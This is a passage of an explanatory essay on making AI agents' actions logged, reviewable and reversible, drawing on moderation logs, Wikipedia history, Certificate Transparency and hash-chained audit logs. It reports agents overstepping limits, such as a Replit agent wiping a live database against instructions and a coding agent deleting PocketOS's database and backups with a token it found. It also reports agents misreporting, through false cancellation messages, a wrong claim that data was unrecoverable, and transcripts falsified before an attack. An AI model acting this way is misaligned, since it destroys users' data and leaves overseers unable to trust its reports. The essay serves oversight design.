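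Respondents also rated protecting privacy and vulnerable users as very important, which conflicts with publishing everything. As a compromise, tech.lgbt suggests publishing regular totals and giving more detail in confidence to people directly affected by a decision. This is more cautious than what respondents asked for. Monthly or quarterly totals wouldn't tell people within a week why they had lost contact with a friend on another server, although tech.lgbt does recommend promptly announcing decisions to cut off another server.

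A log could replace names with labels such as "Moderator 2". A user of Codidact, a network of question-and-answer sites, proposed this in *There should be a full moderation log visible to everyone*, along with replacing exact times with phrases like "3 weeks ago". Another user replied that labels give false protection, because if someone recognises Moderator 2 by writing style or from a single known incident, everything that moderator has done becomes public at once. That user would rather have real names in the log, so that everyone remembers which entries are unsafe to publish.

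The same choice arises for the people who oversee agents. A customer needs to know that a person refused her refund and how to challenge the decision, but she doesn't need the clerk's name. The shop needs the name, or at least a stable label, to notice that one clerk approves every request within two seconds. In the published log, the shop could give clerks new labels every three months. Anyone who identified a clerk from a label would then see three months of that clerk's decisions instead of several years, but outsiders could no longer follow a clerk's habits for longer than that.

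### Whom a public log can hurt

Public announcements can put victims at risk as well as moderators. One respondent to the Mastodon survey warned that when moderators announce a suspension for threats, others may blame the victim and gang up on them. Some people also collect suspensions "like a badge of honor", so they may want the announcement.

In *(In)visible moderation*, Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2022) studied how visibility affects marginalised users. They observed a subreddit for trans men and two categories of live video on Twitch for five weeks in summer 2021. During that time, automated accounts with abusive names and profile pictures followed trans users across Reddit and sent them threatening messages. The subreddit's moderators asked members to report these accounts privately and not to post screenshots. A public log of the bans would have partly undone the moderators' work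 by displaying the abusive account names.

On Twitch, publicizing bans and appeals helped some people and hurt others. One streamer whom Twitch had banned told her viewers about the ban, her legal action and her struggle to return. Most of them would not otherwise have known. Other streamers read out appeals from viewers they had banned, and one asked the audience to vote with an angel or devil emoji. Most of these appeals contained denials or further harassment, so reading them out gave abusive people another chance to be heard.

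Thach and colleagues conclude that platforms should make disputed decisions visible and let people avoid seeing obvious abuse. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which abuse is obvious, and marginalised users complain that moderators get this wrong. A private appeal to someone outside the original team would help, because that person can read the post without making it public.

The critic on Codidact also worried that a user who once caused trouble but has since become a good contributor would have a permanent public record. A moderator of one of the network's sites disagreed and compared the user to a job applicant with an old conviction for theft. He argued that employers should know about the conviction and decide for themselves whether it still matters. Many legal systems, however, hide some old convictions from employers. The moderator did agree to limit the log to established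 members and keep search engines out.

### How Wikipedia hides an entry

Wikipedia administrators can remove harmful material from public view while leaving a record that it existed. They can hide the text of an edit, its summary, the editor's name, or any combination of the three. Readers still see a line in the page's history, but they can't open the hidden parts. Administrators can open them, and any administrator can reverse the decision. On Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's sister site for images and other media, any user may ask an administrator to review whether hiding something was reasonable, according to Wikimedia Commons' *Revision deletion*.

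A stronger form, called suppression, hides material from administrators too. Only a small group of trusted volunteers called oversighters and a few others, such as certain Wikimedia Foundation staff, can read it. Wikipedia's *Oversight/FAQ* tells users to request suppression by private email and never on a public page, since that would draw attention to the material.

In *What Wikipedia Deletes*, West and Lee (2011) examined a year of this work on the English-language Wikipedia. They found 49,161 edits with hidden parts, from 18,907 incidents. Administrators hid the text in about three-quarters of the incidents but rarely hid the editor's name. They also tended to hide too much at first. Of 816 later changes to what readers could see, 69% revealed more and 23% hid more.

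That is a reasonable way to err with somebody's home address, as long as someone checks afterwards. Checking is harder for suppressions, which don't appear in the public deletion log. There were about 5,600 suppression actions in 2010, compared with about 50,500 ordinary ones. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Use suppressed-by-default entries in the deletion log instead of suppression log* points out that the public log has no entry if an oversighter suppresses a whole page while deleting it, and proposes creating the entry but hiding its contents.

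West and Lee also showed that hiding an edit achieves little once someone has a copy. They saved about four million edits in August 2010, soon after editors made them, and checked several months later which ones had hidden parts. They could still read the hidden text, and they found more than 100 suppressed edits that the public log didn't mention. Operators of agents should therefore remove private data before publishing anything.

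### When private conversations became public

Making records public can easily go wrong, as it did with shared chatbot conversations in 2025. ChatGPT users could create a link to a conversation and tick a box to make it "discoverable", which allowed search engines to list it. At the end of July, Fast Company reported that Google was showing thousands of these conversations, including some about mental health, relationships and other intimate subjects. OpenAI removed the option within a day or so and worked with search engines to take the results down, but by then a researcher had copied nearly 100,000 conversations.

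In August, Forbes reported that Google had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The users had only pressed a share button, with no warning that strangers could then find their conversations through search.

The ChatGPT conversations didn't show account names, but some people had typed in enough about themselves for a reader to identify them. Many had ticked a box agreeing to publication, but they probably thought they were only sending a link to a friend. An operator that wants to publish agents' transcripts can't rely on this kind of consent. Deleting names isn't enough either, because "glasses for a wedding this weekend" and a small town might identify the shop's customer.

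An agent's log can expose more than a chat log can, because the agent fetches material that the user never typed. If it searches the user's inbox for a receipt, the search may also return messages from the user's doctor or sister. The sister hasn't agreed to have her messages logged and may not know that the agent exists.

### An agent record that anyone can read

The AI Village shows that a full public record is possible when the agents have no customers. AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, started it in April 2025. Several agents from different developers each have a computer, share a group chat and work towards a goal set by the organisers. Their first goal was to raise money for charity, and they raised about $2,000. Anyone can watch the agents live or replay earlier days.

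The record proved useful in December 2025. The organisers had asked the agents to perform acts of kindness, and on Christmas Day one agent emailed the programmer Rob Pike to thank him for his work. Pike was furious and said so publicly. The software developer Simon Willison then used the Village's public data to reconstruct how the agent had chosen Pike, how it had found his address in the records of his programming work and how it had sent the message. The organisers responded by telling the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

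Willison, an outsider, used the public record to establish the facts within about a day, without asking the organisers for permission, and the organisers then changed how the agents work. Supporters of moderation logs hope for this kind of result. But it depended on Pike being well known and Willison being a skilled investigator, and most people who receive an odd message from an AI agent lack Pike's audience and Willison's skills. The agents had also already sent many other emails.

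Even in the Village, the public record includes people who never agreed to take part. The organisers can limit this by choosing goals that involve fewer of them, but the shop can't because its agent is there to deal with customers.

### Five kinds of reader

For most operators, then, the practical question is which readers should see which parts. The table sets out one possible arrangement for the shop.

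| Reader | What they need | How soon | Who decides what to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | What the agent did to them, the reason, and how to object | The same day, or beforehand if the action is hard to undo | The operator, but only to protect other people; a regulator hears complaints |
| Operator | Everything, with limits on which staff can open transcripts | As the agent works | The operator, within privacy law |
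| Independent investigator | Full transcripts of the incident and a random sample of ordinary runs | Within days | A regulator or other outside body |
| Regulator | Reports of serious incidents, and any other record on request | By the legal deadline | The regulator, within legal limits |
| Public | Totals with error rates, accounts of serious incidents, and a note of what is missing | Every few months; incidents once publication is safe | The operator, with an outside check |

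The person affected by an agent's action has the strongest claim to see a record of it quickly. On 3 March, an automatic message such as "We have cancelled your set of glasses and refunded €64" would have let the customer spot the mistake within minutes. She knew what she had asked for, so she wouldn't have needed to read the agent's reasoning. EU data protection law already lets people request a copy of their personal data, but organisations normally have a month to reply, so the copy could have arrived after her wedding that weekend.

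Some of the people an agent affects aren't customers. Pike had no account with the AI Village, and a rejected job applicant may not know which company's agent read the application. These people can't look up an entry in a log they have never heard of, so an agent's messages to strangers should identify the operator and give an address for complaints.

The operator's access needs limits too. A support clerk might see the request and the order but have to give a reason before opening the full transcript. The shop should record each time someone opens a transcript, since staff, like outsiders, can misuse private data.

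Control over redactions matters most when outsiders are given access. Readers of the report on the Hugging Face attack couldn't check OpenAI's redactions. The EU has a better model for large platforms. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a national regulator decides whether a researcher qualifies for access to internal data. The platform can ask for changes to protect its security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides whether to grant them. Such a procedure may take too long after a serious incident, so an operator should at least have to preserve the transcripts until the regulator decides.

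Wikipedia's method would work well for redactions in transcripts. The published version could say "customer's address hidden, privacy" in place of the address, and an outside reviewer could check the original in a restricted archive. Whoever prepares a transcript will probably hide too much at first, as Wikipedia's administrators did. A cautious program redacting the shop's transcript might remove the names of everything the customer bought, including the kettle, and leave a transcript in which nothing seems wrong. The reviewer should compare a sample of redacted transcripts with the originals and check whether a reader could still see any mistakes.

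Access limits also work only if everyone who receives the data enforces them. Lemmy lets a server's administrators see who voted on each post, and lets moderators see this for their own communities. But the software also sends votes, with usernames, to other servers, which may show them to anyone. An operator that shares transcripts with a model developer, a monitoring company and an auditor has a similar problem, because any of the three could expose them.

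The public can get access to the log later than the other readers, and Prat's model gives a reason to wait until people can judge how a decision turned out. The totals published for the public can be simple. For example, Discourse (2026) reports that on its own forum in 2025, users flagged 2,216 items, automated tools flagged 1,648, and 1,507 posts were deleted. The shop should also publish an error rate that an outsider has checked, because customers would learn more about its agent from that rate than from thousands of redacted transcripts.

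## When can a mistaken action be undone from its record?

A message sent right away would have told the customer that the agent had cancelled her order for a set of glasses, but she would still have needed the shop to restore it. A clerk can do that from the order's previous version, but only while the set is unsold.

Wikipedia mostly avoids this problem, because its editors damage text and the software keeps a copy of every version.

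### Why Wikipedia can check edits afterwards

People can publish changes to most Wikipedia pages before anyone has checked them. This is workable partly because an editor can revert a bad edit just by picking an earlier version. Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl (2011) point out in *Don't Bite the Newbies* that fixing an unwanted edit therefore takes less effort than making it.

Repairs can also be very fast. Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave (2004), in *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations*, searched Wikipedia's histories up to May 2003 for mass deletions, defined as edits that left a page at least 90% smaller than its previous maximum size. Excluding redirects and administrators' edits, they found 3,574 cases, half of which lasted less than 2.8 minutes. They suggest that watchlists, which alert editors to changes in pages they follow, may explain the speed.

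The mean was 7.7 days, so some deletions must have lasted for weeks or months. Some of the 3,574 deletions were well-intentioned, but the pattern was similar for 47 clearly malicious deletions that left an obscenity on the page, which had a median of 1.7 minutes and a mean of 1.8 days.

Viégas and colleagues write that the archive of old versions keeps bad editing from causing permanent harm. This is true of the text, but a reader may act on a false statement about a medicine before an editor removes it. The repair times are also for nearly empty pages, and subtler damage probably lasts much longer.

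Fast repair also depends on monitoring. ClueBot NG, a program that reverts vandalism on the English-language Wikipedia, broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013) treated these breakdowns as natural experiments in *When the Levee Breaks*. While the bot was down, editors could still revert bad edits using the stored versions, but the time they took to do so almost doubled. They also reverted a smaller share of edits at first, though they eventually caught up. An operator that plans to undo its agent's mistakes should find out how long those mistakes would last if its monitoring failed for a week.

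### What a revert costs the person reverted

Reverting an edit takes little effort, but it discards someone else's work. Halfaker and colleagues compared 200,000 edits that another editor had reverted with 200,000 that nobody had reverted. Each edit came from a different registered editor, and the sample left out reverts of vandalism, so most of these editors were presumably trying to help.

The reverted editors had roughly half the odds of still editing eight weeks later, other things being equal. Those who stayed also edited less for a while. Newcomers took more than four weeks to return to the activity level of similar newcomers who hadn't been reverted, while editors with over a year's experience took less than two. The drop lasted longer when an experienced editor did the reverting than when a newcomer did, perhaps because experienced editors are tactless or because they are better at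 spotting people who should leave.

The reverted editors' later work lasted better, with their chance of having another edit reverted falling by about four percentage points, from a base of 11%. They also made smaller changes and removed less long-standing text, so some of the improvement may just be caution. To allow for this, the researchers multiplied the number of words an editor added per day by the number of later versions in which those words survived. On this measure, reverted editors gained more than the others, even when the average included those who had left. The researchers concluded that reverts did Wikipedia more good than harm, although the two groups may have differed in ways they couldn't measure.

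The harm to newcomers may have grown as automated tools took over more of the work of rejecting contributions. In a later article, Halfaker et al. name these tools among the key causes of Wikipedia's falling retention of new editors.

Reverting an AI agent's work won't make it leave, but the agent won't learn from the revert unless its developer feeds the result back. The shop could restore order 2057, and another copy of the agent could make the same guess an hour later. People whose work an agent reverts may react similarly to Wikipedia's newcomers, so an operator should explain the revert and let them object.

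### Were Wikipedia's bots fighting?

Bots can also revert each other. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010 in *Even good bots fight*. On the English edition, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the decade, while a human editor reverted other humans about three times. Bots edit far more than people, and reverts were a smaller share of their edits. But bots were more likely than humans to revert each other back and forth, sometimes for years, in what the paper calls "sterile 'fights'". Most of these exchanges involved links between language editions.

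Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, replied that most of these reverts between bots were routine maintenance. One of their examples is a page that forwards readers to the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the article's title, and a bot called Xqbot updated the forwarding page to match. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and a bot called DarknessBot updated the page again. Because this returned the page to an earlier state, the usual method counts DarknessBot's edit as a revert of Xqbot's. But both bots were running the same code to do the same job. Any disagreement was between the two editors, over the spaces in the title.

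In Geiger and Halfaker's data on articles, nearly 96% of the reverts between bots involved forwarding pages or language links. About 94% of reverts were not followed by a revert in return. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5% of reverts, and at most 4%, were part of a real conflict.

Both researchers were experienced Wikipedia editors, and one worked for the foundation that runs the site, so they may have been inclined to defend it. They also sorted most of the reverts by the bots' own edit summaries, which can be wrong. But they checked random samples against the actual changes and published their data and code. Their account is more convincing because they looked at what the bots were doing, while the earlier study mostly counted reverts. Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves thought the conflict had probably ended after 2013, when Wikipedia moved its language links to a central database.

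A few of the conflicts between bots were real. In July 2016 a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT put them back and CyberBot II deleted them again, which happened 41 times in four days on one page about the Central African Republic's foreign relations. CyberBot II's edit summary still read "Rescuing 1 sources". Another pair of bots kept undoing each other's changes to how links were written for more than two years before anyone noticed.

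An operator can't use the number of reversed actions as an agent's error rate. A customer who cancels an order, reinstates it and cancels it again produces the same pattern as two agents undoing each other's work. Repeated reversals of the same item are still a useful warning. Software could stop both agents after the second round and call a person, which would have cut short CyberBot II's series of 41 reverts.

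### Which actions an agent can take back

Wikipedia's bots nearly always change text that the site controls. The shop's agent did three things on 3 March, and each needs a different kind of repair.

| Kind of action | Example | What repair takes |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly restorable | Changing order 2057 to "cancelled", if the glasses are still in stock | The old status and permission to write it back |
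| Compensable | Refunding €64 | A new payment, which the customer has to accept |
| Final | Telling the customer that her kettle order is cancelled | The shop can send a correction, but she has already read the message |

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. The operator must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever makes the repair must already have permission to write that state back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An ordinary action log may meet none of these conditions. For instance, the hashes in Sharif's proposed log format could verify a restored copy but couldn't supply one.

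The study uses five classes, adding one for actions with no effect and one for changes that are hard to recover from, such as altered access rights. It applies them to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to software. In the draft labels, 333 of the tools have no effect. Of the other 203, 31 are exactly restorable, 18 compensable, 39 hard to recover from and 115 irreversible.

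These numbers are rough. The researchers drafted the labels with AI help. One of them reviewed a sample, also with AI help, and only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the original labels. Most of the others put the tool in a more serious class. The figures also count tools rather than uses, so they don't show how often agents take irreversible actions.

The same action can be reversible in some software and irreversible in other software. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web page, closed the tab without saving and then reopened it. Text in a plain box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. An operator therefore can't label "close tab" as reversible until it has tested recovery with its own software.

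### Snapshots and later work

The most direct way to undo an action is to copy the state beforehand and restore it afterward. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves the agent's context and workspace files before each model decision. If the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the files and context to that point and adds the note so the agent doesn't repeat the failed attempt.

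The test used 82 long engineering tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of them when it could only carry on from its mistakes, and 87.8% when it could rewind. When it could rewind its context but not its files, it completed only 43.9%. The agent then had no memory of changes that were still in its workspace, which seems to be worse than not rewinding.

Restoring the original can work better than repairing the damage. In one task, an agent running on a smaller model had to keep six deliberately broken image files unchanged, but it ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote them with valid images. Without rewinding, the agent made new broken files, which failed to open as intended, but the task failed because they weren't the same files. With rewinding, it recovered the originals and finished the task.

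The tests gave the agent unusually good feedback: after each attempt, it learned the first requirement it hadn't met. The shop's agent had no such feedback until the customer noticed on Friday. The system also restores only workspace files and can't undo network requests or calls to outside services.

By Friday, restoring a snapshot could have done more damage than the original mistake. Returning the shop's whole order database to its state just before 14:07 on Tuesday would have recovered the glasses but erased three days of other people's orders. In a small test by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file, somebody else edited another paragraph, and restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work every time. A program that compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file could remove just the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, it changed nothing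 and left the decision to a person.

A common undo command in Git, which programmers use to keep versions of their code, cancels the latest recorded change. If a colleague had recorded a change after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's change from the current history and left the agent's in place. Undo software has to identify the mistaken entry rather than assume it is the latest one.

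Rewinding can also remove the evidence of a mistake. AgentRewind deliberately clears the abandoned attempt from the agent's context, except for the note. An operator's log should keep the full attempt and add the rewind as a new entry, as Wikipedia's history shows both the vandalism and the revert.

Other systems restore only what the agent remembers. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves a version of an agent's long-term memory at every change, and users can ask for an earlier one in ordinary language. It doesn't try to reverse effects on outside services. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that an operator can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but whether the operator can also restore the world depends on what the agent did. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works offered any kind of rollback, and that undoing a payment, deletion or other outside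 effect was rarer still.

### Compensation and delay

If the agent can't restore the old state, it may be able to take a second action that compensates for the first. Database designers developed this approach in the 1980s for long transactions, which they called sagas. They split the work into steps and gave each step a compensating action. If a step failed, the software ran the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

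*POLAR* (2026) describes two recent systems that adapt this to agents. SagaLLM uses a language model to write the compensating actions while it plans the task. STRATUS, which repairs faults in computer systems, keeps a stack of the actions it has taken, and a separate "Undo Agent" reverses them if a measure of the fault's severity gets worse. For the shop, the compensating actions would be to correct the message, then ask for the €64 again, then reinstate the order. Any of these can fail. If the customer has already spent the money on other glasses, for example, a second charge would make things worse.

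SagaLLM can start compensating only when something reports a failure. On 3 March every tool reported success, so nothing would have triggered a reversal.

The remaining option for final actions is to delay them. Some email programs hold each message for a few seconds after the user presses "send" so the user can still cancel it. The shop could likewise tell the customer immediately that it was about to cancel their order for a set of glasses, then wait an hour before releasing the stock and issuing the refund.

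A delay helps only if someone who can recognise the mistake checks the action during that time. An hour's wait with no message to the customer would have changed nothing. A delay also slows down every correct cancellation, which matters little for a kettle order but could matter a great deal when stopping a suspicious bank transfer.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him it couldn't restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

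In the second, worse case, in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor, had run into a problem in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The hosting company, Railway, kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the agent deleted those too. The newest copy elsewhere was three months old, and rental companies had to piece together their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data and changed the command to delay deletions.

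A perfect log of the agent's actions would not have restored either database. Lemkin got his data back because Replit had kept an earlier state, and PocketOS nearly lost its data because one token could delete both the database and its backups. Operators should keep backups where the agent has no permission to delete them, and practise restoring from them. They also shouldn't rely on the agent to tell them whether data can be recovered, since Lemkin could have lost his by believing it.

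### Undo afterwards or approve first?

An operator can let an agent act and repair its mistakes later, or have a person approve each action first. The expected loss per action without approval is

$$L = p\,(hT + r + D)$$

where *p* is the chance of a mistake, *h* is the harm per hour, *T* is the number of hours until someone notices, *r* is the cost of repair and *D* is any harm that nobody can undo.

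Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 1% of its actions. Each mistake does $20 of harm an hour, takes six hours to notice and costs $30 to repair, with no lasting harm. The expected loss is 1% of $150, or $1.50 per action. If a person's approval costs $2 per action, the operator should repair mistakes afterward instead of requiring approval, even if the person would catch every mistake.

If a mistake also causes $5,000 of harm that nobody can undo, perhaps because the agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, the expected loss rises to $51.50 per action. The $2 approval is then well worth its cost.

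The result depends heavily on *T*, which has to be an average that includes the mistakes people take longest to find. Approval becomes cheaper once that average passes eight and a half hours. Using a typical case instead can be misleading. For Wikipedia's mass deletions, the median repair time of 2.8 minutes puts the cost of the reversible mistake at 31 cents per action, while the mean of 7.7 days puts it at about $37.

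An undo can also fail. Suppose a mistaken deletion does $5,000 of lasting harm only if the backup doesn't work. If one restoration in 100 fails, the expected loss is $2, the same as the cost of approval. An operator that has never tested its backups has little reason to assume they fail less often.

So far, the person approving has caught every mistake, which is unrealistic. If they catch only a share *c*, the operator pays for the approval and for the mistakes that get through:

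$$\text{cost with approval} = a + (1 - c)\,L$$

Here *a* is the $2 cost of approval. The table compares a perfect approver with one who catches 60% of mistakes.

| | No approval | Approver catches all mistakes | Approver catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible mistakes only | $1.50 | $2.00 | $2.60 |
| With $5,000 of lasting harm | $51.50 | $2.00 | $22.60 |

For the irreversible action, approval is worth paying for even if the approver catches only one mistake in 25. But with an imperfect approver, most of the $22.60 is still uncorrected harm, so the operator should look beyond approval. Suppose the operator instead delays each action and notifies the person affected, who stops 80% of the mistakes before they do any harm. The expected loss is then $10.30 without any approver, plus the cost of the delay. Using both the approver and the delay would reduce it to about $6, if the person affected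 still caught 80% of the mistakes that the approver had missed.

Operators can reduce approval requests by requiring approval only for actions they can't reverse, but the reduction may be smaller than they hope. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a policy to recorded test runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The policy would have triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 per run. Saving copies of files before the agent added to them would have eliminated only one of those requests. The simulation saved copies only for that kind of action, so a shop that also kept old order statuses might need fewer approvals.

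A policy that asked only about severe actions would have needed fewer approvals in the harmless runs, 1,087. But in 29 runs where the researchers could trace a successful attack to one action, it would have asked about only nine of those actions, while the fuller policy would have asked about all 29. Eleven of the 29 depended on the researchers treating a visit to a web page as a way for data to leak. The replay also can't show whether a person would have refused the actions.

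The formula doesn't specify whose losses count. The shop pays the $2 for an approval, while the customer bears most of the harm if she has no glasses for the wedding. If the shop counts only its own losses (the €64 sale and a few minutes of a clerk's time), it will conclude that nearly every mistake can be undone with little loss.

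## How can a log hold its own keepers to account?

The shop also keeps the log that shows what the customer lost. If she complained to a consumer authority about her glasses, somebody at the shop could delete the entry for order 2057, or change the number to 2041, before the authority saw it. The log is evidence against the shop only if the shop can't rewrite it unnoticed.

### Copies in other people's hands

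A Discourse forum normally keeps its own record of what its staff do. An answer in *How to remove admin logs* explains how the site's operator can erase the whole record from the server's command line.

This is harder on Lemmy because its servers exchange log entries as well as posts, and each server stores its own copy. If administrators delete an entry from their own server, the software gives them no way to delete the copies on other servers. Anyone who suspects tampering can compare the versions.

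The copies also differ for innocent reasons. In the discussion between okwhateverdude and wjs018, a user trying to find out why a comment had disappeared noticed that another server had many, but not all, of the entries from lemmy.world, where the comment was posted. Lemmy doesn't send every type of entry to other servers. Also, when moderators ban someone and delete all of that person's comments, the log may list only the ban. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that somebody removed it.

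Copying the shop's log to outsiders would protect it in the same way, but would also reveal the customers' names and messages. The shop can avoid this by giving outsiders only a short code computed from the log.

### A chain of three entries

The code is a hash, like those in Sharif's proposed log format. Changing even one character of the text produces a completely different hash. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's code from the entry's text together with the code of the entry before it:

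$$c_i = H(\text{entry}_i,\ c_{i-1})$$

*H* is the hash function and *c* is the resulting code. The shop's log for 3 March might look like this, with invented codes that are much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Text | Code of the previous entry | Code of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:06:51. find_orders. Result: 2041, 2057 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:07:12. cancel_order (2057) | 7c1e | b920 |
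| 3 | 14:07:13. Refund €64 | b920 | 41fa |

Suppose a clerk changes 2057 to 2041 in the second entry. That entry's code becomes, say, 05d3, but the third entry still contains the old code, b920, so anyone who recomputes the codes will see that something has changed.

A more careful clerk would also recompute the third entry's code, which might change it from 41fa to 9a6c. The altered log would then be consistent, and only someone who knew that the last code used to be 41fa could expose the change. Someone outside the shop therefore needs to have saved that code. For example, the shop could include the latest code in each confirmation email, which would give customers the evidence without letting them read one another's orders.

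*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes a free program that keeps a chain like this for AI agents. A company that holds its own chain can still delete an embarrassing day's entries and recompute the rest. The remedy is a witness, an outside party that regularly stores the number of entries and the latest code. The program's developer, Brian Kuan, plans to fund the work by selling a witness service, so he has a financial interest in recommending one, but the three-entry example shows why a witness is needed.

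### How public logs exposed bad certificates

The web has used public logs of this kind for more than a decade. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a digital document confirming that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates. In 2011 somebody hacked the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued hundreds of false ones.

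The attack helped motivate Certificate Transparency, a system in which several independent organisations run public logs of certificates. The logs are append-only, meaning their operators can add entries but can't change or remove them unnoticed. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have received it. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

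The software combines each log's entries into a single code by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one code remains. To prove that a particular certificate is among a million entries, the log's operator needs to supply only about 20 codes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. Outsiders can also compare the final codes they receive to check whether the operator is showing different logs to different people.

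In September 2015, Google found a log entry for a google.com certificate it hadn't requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Symantec, a large certification authority, had issued it during an internal test. The certificate was valid for only one day, and Google had no reason to believe it had put users at risk.

Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates issued without the knowledge of the domains' owners. Google then found several more using the public logs and "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). After a second audit, Symantec admitted to another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 certificates for domains that nobody had registered. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* dates the practice to 2009.

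Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. After further problems, the main browser makers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates altogether. This case shows accountability in Bovens's full sense because the log gave Google evidence missing from Symantec's own report, and Google could impose a serious penalty. A certificate is useless if browsers reject it.

But public logs don't help if nobody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the network company Cloudflare. All 12 were in the public logs. Cloudflare runs one of these logs and sells a service that warns customers about such certificates, but it didn't notice these until outsiders reported them in September 2025.

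Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that the company's warning system ignored certificates for numerical addresses. Cloudflare had also left alerts off for some domains because it had too many legitimate certificates for staff to review the alerts by hand. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the unauthorized certificates, but it had overlooked them for about 18 months despite its expertise and direct interest in the entries. A shop's customers may therefore also miss problems when they check a log of its agent's actions.

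### Versions for AI agents

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) apply these methods to agents. Their program records what the agent proposed, which rules the software checked, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed. It also records the agent's sources and software version, and any other agent that gave it the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some developers may forbid customers to log it.

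The program chains the entries, seals them in batches, and writes each batch's code to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy. The details of the agent's actions stay in encrypted storage, and the operator can give an auditor the keys to some entries without revealing the rest.

The researchers tested the program mainly on simulated agents. A fully protected entry took about 48 microseconds to write and 512 bytes to store, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain one. The larger figures are totals, although the abstract presents them as what the protection adds. Even the full 48 microseconds is tiny next to the time an agent spends waiting for a model or a website.

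The researchers also tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different places. The hash chain alone revealed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its code. Sealing the entries in batches made those changes detectable too. Only the codes on the blockchain exposed a complete second version of the log, like the one the careful clerk produced. The reported detection rate of 100% therefore means ten out of ten for each known kind of attack, under the researchers' assumptions about which evidence survives.

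Publishing one code per 100 entries would cost an estimated $6,885 for 100,000 entries on the Ethereum blockchain, or $2.30 on a network built on top of it. If the agent takes one action per second, somebody who controls the computer has up to 100 seconds to rewrite an entry before its code becomes public. Publishing ten times as often would shorten this to ten seconds but cost ten times as much.

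Most organizations probably don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that two parties who already agree on an auditor may do better with a shared log or a timestamping service. A blockchain is more useful when the parties had not agreed on an auditor before the dispute, for example when one company's agent passed a task to another company's agent and something went wrong.

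A different design relies less on any single recorder. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that the user's software, the agent and each outside service record their own side of an event, with a shared identifier linking the records. In the shop example, separate systems would record the customer's message, the agent's call to the cancellation tool and the order system's response.

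Like Sharif's format, this is a draft submitted to the IETF, and it was due to expire on 19 November 2026 unless renewed. It covers oversight better than Sharif's, with record types for conversations, actions, the delegation of authority and changes in permission, and it includes approvals and refusals. But the shared identifier creates a privacy problem, because services could use it to piece together what one person's agent has done across many websites. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest using different identifiers for different services where nobody needs to link them.

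### Was the entry true, and is anything missing?

A hash chain protects whatever somebody puts into it, including mistakes and lies. The shop's agent falsely told the customer that it had cancelled her kettle order, and a chain would have preserved that statement. The record would still help her, because the shop couldn't later deny that the agent said it. But if an agent falsifies its transcript as it works, as some did before the attack on Hugging Face, sealing the transcript only preserves the false version.

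The chain also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded, so the log will look intact even if an agent acts without going through the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness isn't one of their goals.

Numbering the entries helps a little. A reader who finds entries 411, 412 and 414 can tell that 413 is missing. But this works only for entries that were numbered before they were removed, and an operator who renumbers the rest can hide the gap from anyone without an earlier copy.

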